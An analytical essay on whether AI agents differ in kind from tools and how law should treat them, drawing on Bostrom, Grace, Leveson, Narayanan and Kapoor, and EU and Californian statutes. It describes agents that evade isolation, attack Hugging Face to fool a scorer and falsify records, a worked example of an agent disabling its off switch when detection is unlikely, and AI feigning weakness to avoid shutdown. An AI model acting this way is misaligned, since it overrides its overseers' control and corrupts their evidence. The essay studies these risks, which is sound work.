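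A gradual increase in the role of AI doesn't guarantee a gradual increase in the speed of research. If AI does its share of the work instantly and nothing else gets in the way, automating 50% of the work makes research twice as fast, 90% makes it ten times as fast, and 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few tasks. Those are likely to be the hardest to automate, or to consist of waiting for an experiment to finish, so a company could stay at 90% automation for a long time.

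Some of the remaining steps also take place outside the company. An AI system that had designed a better successor would still need a data centre to train it in. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

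## Whether AI systems pursue ends their users did not set

Whether AI systems are comparable to tools depends more on who sets their ends than on any of the other four questions. If people always set the ends, a system that reasons better than they do is still a very powerful tool, and the main worry is who controls it. But if the system can come to pursue ends that nobody set, better reasoning makes it harder to stop.

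The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear such a machine confuse ability with ambition. In a 2015 remark quoted in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, he says that stories about robots seizing power project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a shorter version from 2018, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave a biological argument for the same view in 2019. They wrote that social primates evolved a drive to dominate because they competed for rank, and that intelligence alone does not produce that drive.

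Skeptics such as Pinker are right that intelligence alone does not make a machine seek power. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does nothing to stop someone closing it in the middle of a game. Bostrom shares their premise that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Pinker infers from it that a clever machine need not want power, and Bostrom infers that it need not want what people want. Both inferences are valid, so the disagreement is about which goals machines will get from their makers and what pursuing those goals will involve.

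Others say that AI is only a tool because people write its goals. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy discuss an example in which designers give a robot dog the ability to gallop and the goal of saving its battery, and the dog accidentally hurts a child. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who study the ethics of computing, answer that the designers should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that this judgment relies on hindsight. The designers are responsible for the injury either way, but setting all the dog's goals did not let them foresee everything it would do.

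### The heat-seeking missile

Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, wrote the Scientific American article that quotes Pinker. One of the ideas he criticizes is Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI assigned to make paperclips that uses up every atom within reach, including those in people. Shermer objects that a computer could "want" to do this only if it had emotions.

The mathematician Olle Häggström answered him in a 2017 blog post, which Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote. A heat-seeking missile steers left when it detects something warm to its left. If steering at a target required aggression, the missile could not do it, and nobody would need to worry about it. Whether to call the missile aggressive is a question about words, and the answer does not change the danger to the pilot it is chasing.

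This refutes Shermer's point about emotions, but it doesn't show that an AI would steer towards anything harmful. Somebody built the missile to destroy aircraft and somebody else fired it. The example is more useful for showing that a purpose can be built into a machine with no general reasoning at all:

| | Does not steer towards a result | Steers towards a result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ability | Pocket calculator | Thermostat, heat-seeking missile |
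| General reasoning | Chatbot that answers one question and stops | Agent that a firm leaves to run a project |

Even a missile's built-in goal can differ from what its makers wanted. The makers of early heat-seeking missiles wanted them to hit aircraft but built them to follow heat, so the missiles sometimes turned towards the sun. Pilots still release burning flares to draw missiles away. But a missile following a flare cannot recognise its mistake or find another route to the aircraft, and it runs out of fuel within a minute or so.

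Shermer also quotes the science writer Michael Chorost, who says that an AI that wants anything will live in a world of rewards and punishments, including punishments from people. This is a better argument than the one about emotions, because people can deter a system that has goals. But deterrence works only if people notice the offence, so it also gives the system a reason to hide what it does.

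### Why different goals can lead to the same behaviour

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and improve their own abilities. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 and called such aims *instrumental*, meaning that they are useful for reaching some other goal, so a machine would not need to fear death to protect itself.

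Suppose a museum tells an agent to keep its website online for a year, and the agent judges every plan by the chance that the site stays up. That chance is 90% if the agent keeps running and 50% if somebody switches the agent off partway through. There is a 20% chance that the museum will switch it off to save money. If the agent leaves its off switch alone, the chance that the site stays up is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%. If it disables the switch, the chance is 90%. A second server might raise the chance further, so the agent also has a use for money.

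Now suppose the museum would take the whole site down if it discovered the tampering. If the chance of discovery is 30%, disabling the switch lowers the site's chance to 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, so the agent does better to leave the switch alone. Tampering helps only when the chance of discovery is below about 9%. Monitoring can therefore change what the agent does without changing its goal, as long as the agent can't evade the monitoring.

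Shermer quotes Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, suggesting that people would notice an AI misbehaving and turn it off. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, replies that a smart AI could predict this and avoid making anyone nervous, for example by pretending to be less capable than it is. Her reply assumes a system that plans far ahead and understands its overseers, so it doesn't apply to simpler systems.

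Grace gives an example of how an AI could come into conflict with people even when their aims are compatible. One person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, the two will compete for it.

None of this applies to every goal. Grace notes that a system might have a goal that is easy to satisfy, or care only about the near future. An agent that has to book a table for tonight, for example, gains very little from acquiring more resources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise says that resources or continued operation could become useful to a system, depending on its objective and constraints, but that capable AI need not seek power or resist intervention.

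Carlsmith narrows the argument to systems that meet three conditions. The first is *advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best people at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. The second is *agentic planning*: the system makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives. The third is *strategic awareness*: the system has a reasonably accurate model of what it could do if it gained or kept power over people. A chess program plans but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the board. A chatbot may be able to explain how a coup works without having any plan that a coup would advance.

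In 2021 Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070. If they were, he thought it 80% likely that people would have strong incentives to build them. He thought it only 40% likely that safe versions would be much harder to build than versions that looked attractive but would seek power in unintended ways. He was therefore less confident that the systems would have harmful aims than that people would want them.

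### How much goal-directedness a useful system needs

Grace thinks "goal-directed" is too vague to support the argument. One precise meaning is *utility maximisation*, which means always choosing the option that scores highest on a fixed measure of how good outcomes are. A perfect maximiser would take every opportunity to raise its score, so it would be dangerous with many different goals. But the economic case for goal-directed AI is only a case for systems that get work done without constant instruction, and these might be far from maximisers.

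Grace describes a range of systems that starts with a thermostat. A better one might also open and close the windows. Far along the range is a system nobody wants, which keeps the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. Grace also imagines a house-tidying robot made of a huge number of fixed rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It could tidy the house reliably without looking for new ways to do so, and nothing in its rules would push it to start looking.

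One reason to expect systems to become more like maximisers is that inconsistent preferences can be exploited. A trader who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up holding the original fruit. A system that noticed this might correct itself, but Grace argues that the correction may fail. For example, a system might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears and prefer pears to apples. If it corrects itself by valuing oranges the same as pears, it now prefers bananas to oranges, and its preferences are still circular. She admits that such failures are probably rarer than successes, so her example shows that the effect of the pressure towards consistency has to be measured rather than assumed.

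Grace also points out that customers don't want the side effects of extreme goal-directedness. Employers, for example, often prefer someone who follows the rules predictably to someone who advances the company's interests in unforeseen ways. This preference should limit how single-minded commercial AI becomes, though Grace notes that the limit is weaker when the side effects fall on people who aren't customers.

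### Building AI as a tool

In a 2012 critique of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky proposed designing AI to avoid the problem. His model was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. A more capable AI could similarly calculate which action best served any given aim, explain the answer and leave the user to decide. He thought the institute had paid too little attention to this option.

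The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools, for two reasons. A firm whose AI acts directly saves the cost and delay of having a person approve each step, as the firm in the invoice example did when it stopped checking most of its payments. Agents should also become more intelligent, because a system that chooses which data to study and which experiments to run learns faster than one that waits for a person to choose. If Gwern is right, one careful company that builds only tools will not stop others from selling agents.

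In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler, then at Oxford, offered a third possibility. He argued that AI was developing as a collection of services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new ones, so AI could improve AI without any one system having a long-term goal. He also argued that people could combine services to get everything they would want from a superintelligent agent. Drexler's proposal allows a service to act as an agent within its task, which makes the proposal less vulnerable to Gwern's economic argument, but it depends on each service staying within its task.

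Companies have since built agents in large numbers. In a McKinsey survey from the summer of 2025, 23% of respondents said their organisation was scaling up AI agents somewhere in the business, and another 39% said it was experimenting with them. No more than 10% reported scaling them in any single business function. Use has probably grown since, and AI companies use agents much more than their customers do. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for a single set of tests.

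Gwern's forecast about demand has held up better than the hope that AI would stay in the advisory role Karnofsky described. In 2022 Grace wrote that if her objections were right, demand might be mostly for systems that turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. That now looks less likely, but this change doesn't refute her point that useful agents can be far from maximisers. Most agents today do one job and stop, as Drexler expected.

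### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's July tests measured how well its models could attack software. The company had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the tests and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated anyway, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks, which the test's developers had included by mistake.

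Fortune (2026) reported in July that the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face, an outside company, were after the test's answers, which were stored there. A month later METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how each agent had found its answer, but OpenAI had apparently never set up such a check.

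METR's conclusion about motive is less certain than its count of the agents. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long records, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

On one reading, the agents pursued an end that nobody had set. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, which appeared before METR's report, traces the behaviour to training. Early language models learned mainly to predict text, but companies then trained models to complete tasks such as programming and hacking, which could have taught them to aim at success itself, by any means. The post grants that the AI was in some sense only doing what it was told, but so was the paperclip maker in Bostrom's thought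 experiment.

On the other reading, people gave the agents a badly specified task and failed to contain them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge told Fortune that the system followed its goal in an unexpected way but "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal". Philip Torr of Oxford told Scientific American that the case shows "the problem of misspecified goals". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says very basic engineering would have prevented the attack. She thinks talk of autonomy excuses OpenAI while making its products look powerful. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) also objects to the word "rogue", on the grounds that it distracts investigators from managers' decisions.

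OpenAI and Ó hÉigeartaigh seem to contradict each other because they use "goal" for different things. To measure hacking skill, OpenAI gave each agent the task of breaking into a particular program in a particular way. A passing score was supposed to be evidence that the agent had done this. The agents aimed at the score, like the missile that follows heat towards a flare. They therefore abandoned their goal only if "goal" means the task rather than the score.

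METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks, which is hard to explain as a literal-minded reading of instructions. In an earlier podcast debate with Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant by an incomplete instruction, according to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*. The agents understood where their task ended, but this didn't stop them. Russell had replied to Mitchell that a capable system can pursue goals that are good or bad for people.

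Some agents also risked failing their own tests in experiments meant to get information for the others, although nobody had asked them to work as a team. An agent that only wanted to pass its own test would have no reason to do this. Some had concluded that their own chances were already spoiled, so they may have thought they had little to lose, but that doesn't explain why they helped.

Khlaaf may still be right that better engineering would have prevented the attack. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that companies have run tests of this kind for years, but that the models have become more capable. A test environment that was good enough for weaker models may not be good enough for stronger ones. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, says that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless their training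 teaches them otherwise. If so, relying on the task description won't work, because nobody can list every forbidden means in advance.

The agents in this incident were not trying to escape human control permanently. Astral Codex Ten cites policy analyst Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, and one that has left its company's servers and acts to avoid being controlled. The agents did look for ways to alter the records of their own work, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. The agents falsified records to deceive the scorer, but the changes could also have misled a human investigator.

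It was not the only such case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did something their users had not wanted, escaped from a test or falsified their results. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many times companies ran such agents. Even in the July tests, most agents never joined the attack, though many may never have found the other agents' messages.

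Some unintended behaviour is trivial. Astral Codex Ten reports that the language model GPT-5.1 silently opened a calculator and added 1 and 1 in about 5% of unrelated conversations, apparently because its training had rewarded using the calculator. No user had asked for the sum, and it hurt nobody. This fits Grace's argument that AI can differ somewhat from what people want without causing a catastrophe. She compares values to faces, which image programs learn well enough that they rarely leave out the nose. But small differences matter more when a system has the means to act on them, and a habit like GPT-5.1's would be more worrying in a system that controlled a bank account.

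### A car that cheated on a test

A car can also be designed to cheat on a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test, partly because the steering wheel stayed still while the wheels turned, and reduced the car's emissions until the test was over. This deceived regulators for years, but engineers had written the instructions for it, and investigators could find the people who had approved them.

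Without that software, a Volkswagen that could not meet the emissions limit would have failed the test. A faulty car might have rolled off the test stand and injured a technician, but a wall would have stopped it. The car could not have investigated how the laboratory scored the results, contacted the other cars waiting outside or broken into another company's computers for information about the equipment. OpenAI's agents did the equivalent of all three, though nobody at OpenAI had written a plan for any of them.

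## When a machine should be regulated as a separate kind of hazard

A wall stops a faulty Volkswagen but would not have stopped OpenAI's agents. That doesn't mean the agents need a law of their own, since one set of rules can cover machines as different as chainsaws and car lifts. By the test for a difference in kind, a machine belongs in an existing class if stricter versions of that class's safeguards would work on it. The five questions help to decide this:

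- If a machine doesn't respond to precautions, or responds only within one task, ordinary product rules suit it, however dangerous it is. Inspectors can list the ways it causes harm and require a guard against each.
- If it responds and also has a wide range, that list will always be incomplete. The rules then have to limit what the machine can reach and require tests of the machine itself, whatever its owner bought it for.
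- Power and self-improvement affect when the rules should begin. Compensation after an accident may be enough for small, reversible harm. If a system could do serious damage while its makers were still developing it, rules that start at the point of sale come too late.
- Purpose affects who should answer for the harm. If users reliably set the end, the law can concentrate on users. If training can give a system another aim, the developer has to answer for that.

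The table applies the questions to four machines and marks how well anyone knows each answer.

| | Car | Thermal camera | Chess program | AI agent that writes and runs code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Carries people and goods (measured) | Turns heat into a picture (measured) | Plays one game (measured) | Does many kinds of work on a computer, with gaps (measured, though no test covers everything) |
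| Response | None without a driver (measured) | None (measured) | Counters threats on the board (measured) | Some agents got round their isolation in July 2026 (measured in tests, unknown in ordinary use) |
| Power | Great in total, but limited in each crash by energy and space (measured) | None until somebody connects it to something (measured) | None outside the game (measured) | One model took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts (measured); effect on defended networks (disputed) |
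| Self-improvement | Almost none (measured) | None (measured) | Some programs learn by playing themselves, but only at chess (measured) | Helps with AI research, perhaps not enough to sustain an acceleration (disputed) |
| Purpose | The driver's (measured) | The viewer's (measured) | Winning, which the programmers chose (measured) | The owner sets a task, but training may add other aims (disputed) |
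| What would change its class | Driving software that could also do unrelated work | Nothing about the camera alone; connecting it to a gas valve calls for stricter rules of the same sort | A wider range | Proof that agents stay within the limits people set |

The agent's place in the table depends mostly on its range and response, which have been measured, and much less on its purpose, which people dispute. A law could therefore require a company to contain its agents without deciding whether the July agents had goals of their own. Engineers can also make an agent more like the chess program by letting it read and change only a single folder, with no internet connection, which leaves it little opportunity to do anything else. But this depends on the confinement working, and OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents in July too.

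### Failures of parts and failures of control

Engineers have traditionally made machines safer by using more reliable parts and fitting spares. Boeing took this approach on the 737 MAX by comparing the readings from two vanes. Haddon's barriers against energy limit injury when prevention fails.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks this approach misses much of what now goes wrong. She argues in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004) that it focuses on failure events in fixed designs, so it deals poorly with software errors, complicated human decisions and the organisations around a machine. The trade magazine Control quotes her as saying that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed".

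The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 is probably an example. Investigators thought the most likely explanation was that the legs jolted the touchdown sensors as they unfolded. The software would then have recorded a touchdown and switched off the engines when it began to use that information, about 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew that such sensors could give a brief false signal, and the program met its written requirements. A spare computer running the same program would also have switched off the engines.

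In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson asks engineers to look beyond blame and include social and organisational structures when they explain accidents. She treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, such as a person, a program or a regulator, has to keep a process within limits. It sends instructions, receives information about the results and uses a model of the process to choose what to do next. An accident can happen if nobody sets the right limit, an instruction comes too late, information is missing or the model is wrong. The lander's software had a wrong model, in which the spacecraft had already landed.

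The same analysis works well for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI required the agents to stay isolated, but its systems failed to enforce this limit. The designers had a wrong model of their own test because they didn't know some tasks were impossible. When the agents began to exchange messages, no safeguard stopped them in time. An investigator could find all this without a new theory of AI, which supports Khlaaf's view that basic engineering would have prevented the attack.

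Some agents falsified records of their work, which a pump doesn't do. Leveson's approach can still represent an agent that misleads its overseers, because it already includes people, who sometimes falsify records too. In 2014 William Young and Leveson also extended it to computer security, where an intruder may forge the information that a controller receives.

Leveson's account cannot supply the missing control, however. An engineer who wants to keep a tank from overflowing knows how water behaves and can choose a suitable valve. Nobody can yet inspect a large AI model and work out what it will do in every new situation. Leveson's account therefore weakens the case for a separate theory of AI accidents more than the case for a separate law. Medicines obey ordinary chemistry, but they have their own laws because a patient can't tell from looking at a pill whether it works.

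### Rules for each use

In 2024 California's legislature was debating a bill that would have made developers of large AI models liable for some of the harm their models caused. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, objected by comparing AI to an electric motor. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and Ng thought the law should regulate those products rather than the motor.

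Regulating machines according to their use has a good record. The regulator of dialysis machines knows which errors kill patients, and its rules don't burden people who want a blender. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor describes several industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking. Regulation ended this by making the companies bear the cost of the harm. Aviation regulators have held AI to their existing standards instead of lowering them to encourage its adoption.

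Rules for each use work less well when nobody can trace the harm to a product, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out about social media. After a car crash, investigators can usually tell whether the brakes failed, but researchers still disagree about what recommendation programs do to their users. Such rules also work less well when a machine can act outside the use it was approved for. A motor stays in the blender, but an agent that a company buys to test its own software might break into somebody else's, which no regulator would have approved.

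### Resilience and the nuclear comparison

Narayanan and Kapoor support sector rules but add a broader strategy they call resilience, which means preparing society to limit and absorb harm. They want governments to fund research on how people actually misuse AI, require companies to report accidents, protect whistleblowers and help defenders adopt AI. They would put most defences where attacks arrive rather than inside the model. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no way to detect whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but an email filter can block a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

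Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call *nonproliferation*, which includes licences to build powerful models and bans on releasing them openly. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, and that as costs fall, governments would have to watch more and more people to enforce the restrictions. If only a few companies remained, one flaw could affect every product built on their models, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The two also doubt that a liberal state can legitimately restrict people's freedom because of a forecast that reasonable citizens reject.

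Narayanan and Kapoor set military AI aside and say that nuclear power is the right comparison for AI accidents. People often compare AI to nuclear weapons instead, which makes nonproliferation look natural. Countries raced to build bombs but not unsafe power stations, because a country that built an unsafe station suffered most of the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no straightforward reason for governments to compete by neglecting AI safety.

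A bomb is a poor model for an accident, since its makers intend the explosion. But nuclear power isn't a good example of an ordinary technology either, because an operator normally needs a licence before building a reactor, and international inspectors check what happens to the fuel. A reactor accident can also cause damage in other countries. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Britain restricted the sale of sheep from parts of Wales until 2012. The July attack likewise harmed outsiders, since OpenAI ran the tests and another company suffered the break-in.

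That attack also raises a problem for their view that the risks of AI come mainly from deploying it in the world, not from developing it. They describe a robot that is told to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible", takes the instruction too literally and steals them. They expect its makers to shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with important decisions. In July the unwanted behaviour did appear in a test, as they would predict, but the test harmed an outsider.

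Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, one that research might show to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Astronomers could safely wait for better data because observing an asteroid doesn't change its path. But learning whether a more capable AI is dangerous may require building one, so the research can create some of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that researchers can learn a lot from today's systems, but it is uncertain how much of that would apply to later ones.

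They also acknowledge that, if they are wrong, pursuing resilience by encouraging competition and open release would make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend encouraging both cautiously and being ready to change course.

### Limits on development

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the opposite view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so nobody can reliably choose a system's aims. If a superintelligence had the wrong aims, people would not survive to correct the mistake. Tests on weaker systems would not be enough, because the first system able to defeat its makers would be the first real test of their methods. They conclude that governments should stop anyone from building superintelligence.

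In 2023 Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty to regulate AI. Its main provision is a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train an AI system. It would also commit countries to emergency plans, protection for whistleblowers and negotiations on an international agency to enforce the cap. Supporters point out that the most advanced chips come from very few factories, which makes them easier to track than software.

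Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a much stricter threshold, under which nobody could keep more than the equivalent of eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. If such a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, eight of them would need about 99 years to do 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of a leading model's training in 2023 or 2024. A company with 100,000 chips could do it in three days. Such a low limit makes more sense if algorithms improve. If they became three times as efficient every year, then after four years eight chips could match the same model in about 15 months. Some of that progress may not help at small scale, so the real time would probably be longer.

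This calculation explains why Yudkowsky and Soares want both a low threshold and a ban on research into more efficient methods. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that enforcement would have to become harsher as costs fell, until inspectors were checking ordinary offices. A treaty might still delay dangerous systems for some years, which would be valuable if people used the time to learn how to control them.

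The three positions make different assumptions about the five questions:

| | Rules for each use | Resilience | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The buyer's choice of use narrows it enough | It is wide, so defences should protect whatever an attacker might target | It is too wide for anyone to list the dangers |
| Response | Testing the finished product will reveal it | Defenders who also use AI can keep up | A superintelligence will get round the defences |
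| Power | It depends on what the product controls | People can limit it even as capability grows | Enough capability will bring it |
| Self-improvement | It is slow enough for regulators to revise their rules | It will be gradual | It may be too fast for rules written afterwards |
| Purpose | The user sets it | People and organisations set it, and deception is an engineering problem | Nobody can yet set it reliably |

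A government could combine parts of all three. It could regulate X-ray-reading software as a medical device, require accident reports from every AI company and set a threshold above which developers need permission. But it could not both encourage the open release of the most powerful models and keep them under a cap.

### What current laws cover

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines general-purpose models by their ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. European Commission guidance gives a model trained only to play chess or video games as an example that falls outside this definition. The Act puts general-purpose models whose capabilities are among the most advanced in a separate, stricter class, for models with *systemic risk*. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of a model in this class must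 test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A common estimate is that training a model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a piece of a word) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, though the resulting model is hardly more dangerous. The Commission can therefore add a model below the threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it doesn't belong in the class.

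A fixed threshold can become both too narrow and too wide. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations with about 4 × 10²³ three years later, and the presumption would not cover the new model. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would let more companies exceed the threshold with models that were no longer among the most advanced.

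The phrase "systemic risk" comes from bank regulation, where it refers to the danger that one bank's failure will spread to others. The Act uses it for harm that can spread through the products built on a model. This implies a comparison with a large bank, or with a part that many manufacturers buy, such as the defective Takata airbags that more than a dozen carmakers had to recall, rather than with an opponent. The Commission does, however, include loss of control among the risks that developers should assess.

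The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act (European Union, 2026), the Commission alone supervises those models. The amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire, until December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products until August 2028.

The European Union has a separate law for machinery, the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023), which will apply from 20 January 2027. Its strict list includes car lifts, cartridge-powered nail guns and safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. An outside body must assess everything on that list, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Chainsaws are on a less strict list, although they are more dangerous than a safety component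 such as a camera that stops a machine when somebody comes too close.

Under the regulation, one reason for putting a machine on the stricter list is that its category poses a serious potential risk and the methods for assessing new technology are uncertain. The ways a chainsaw can injure people are well known, but a program that learns may change after it has been assessed. The manufacturer must also consider foreseeable changes in the program's behaviour. The law treats the learning component as a dangerous tool that is hard to inspect, so it needs stricter versions of the usual safeguards but not a separate class.

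How many machines this covers depends on the meaning of "self-evolving". Suppose a camera learned to recognise hands from photographs, but its maker stopped its learning before selling it. On a narrow reading, the camera isn't self-evolving because it can't change in the factory. The testing company Intertek (2025) reads the phrase more widely, because behaviour that evolved during training shows up later in use. On that reading, most machine-learning safety components would need an outside assessment. Intertek sells such assessments, so it has an interest in the wide reading, but it is right that a fixed program can still behave unpredictably. The wide reading would also cover trained programs simple enough for an engineer to check in an afternoon.

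The Digital Omnibus moved AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and into these sector rules. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. This approach follows the first of the three positions, at least for machines with moving parts. The Machinery Regulation doesn't normally cover an agent that writes and runs code on a laptop, because the agent has no moving parts.

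Product liability law covers such an agent once somebody sells it. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that all 27 member states must write it into national law by 9 December that year. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its sale. If a defect is too complicated for the claimant to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.

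The directive treats a defective AI system like a lawnmower with a loose blade. This works when a program injures a customer who bought it, but it would have done little for Hugging Face, because only people can claim compensation, not companies, and a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. Manufacturers also have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state removes that defence. A brake manufacturer can seldom use it, but the developer of a new kind of AI model might be able to use it often.

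The same directive leaves nuclear accidents to international conventions where those apply. European law therefore already treats nuclear technology, which Narayanan and Kapoor choose as their comparison, as a separate class for liability.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. The definition includes a model that escapes its developer's control, so the law comes closest to treating an AI system as something that responds to precautions.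 But it only requires developers to disclose and report, as the owner of a running chemical plant might have to, and doesn't require permission to build.

The Californian law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use, whereas the European AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Even so, the company might not have had to report the July attack under the Californian law. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in injured nobody. Deceiving the developer can also count, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke deception.
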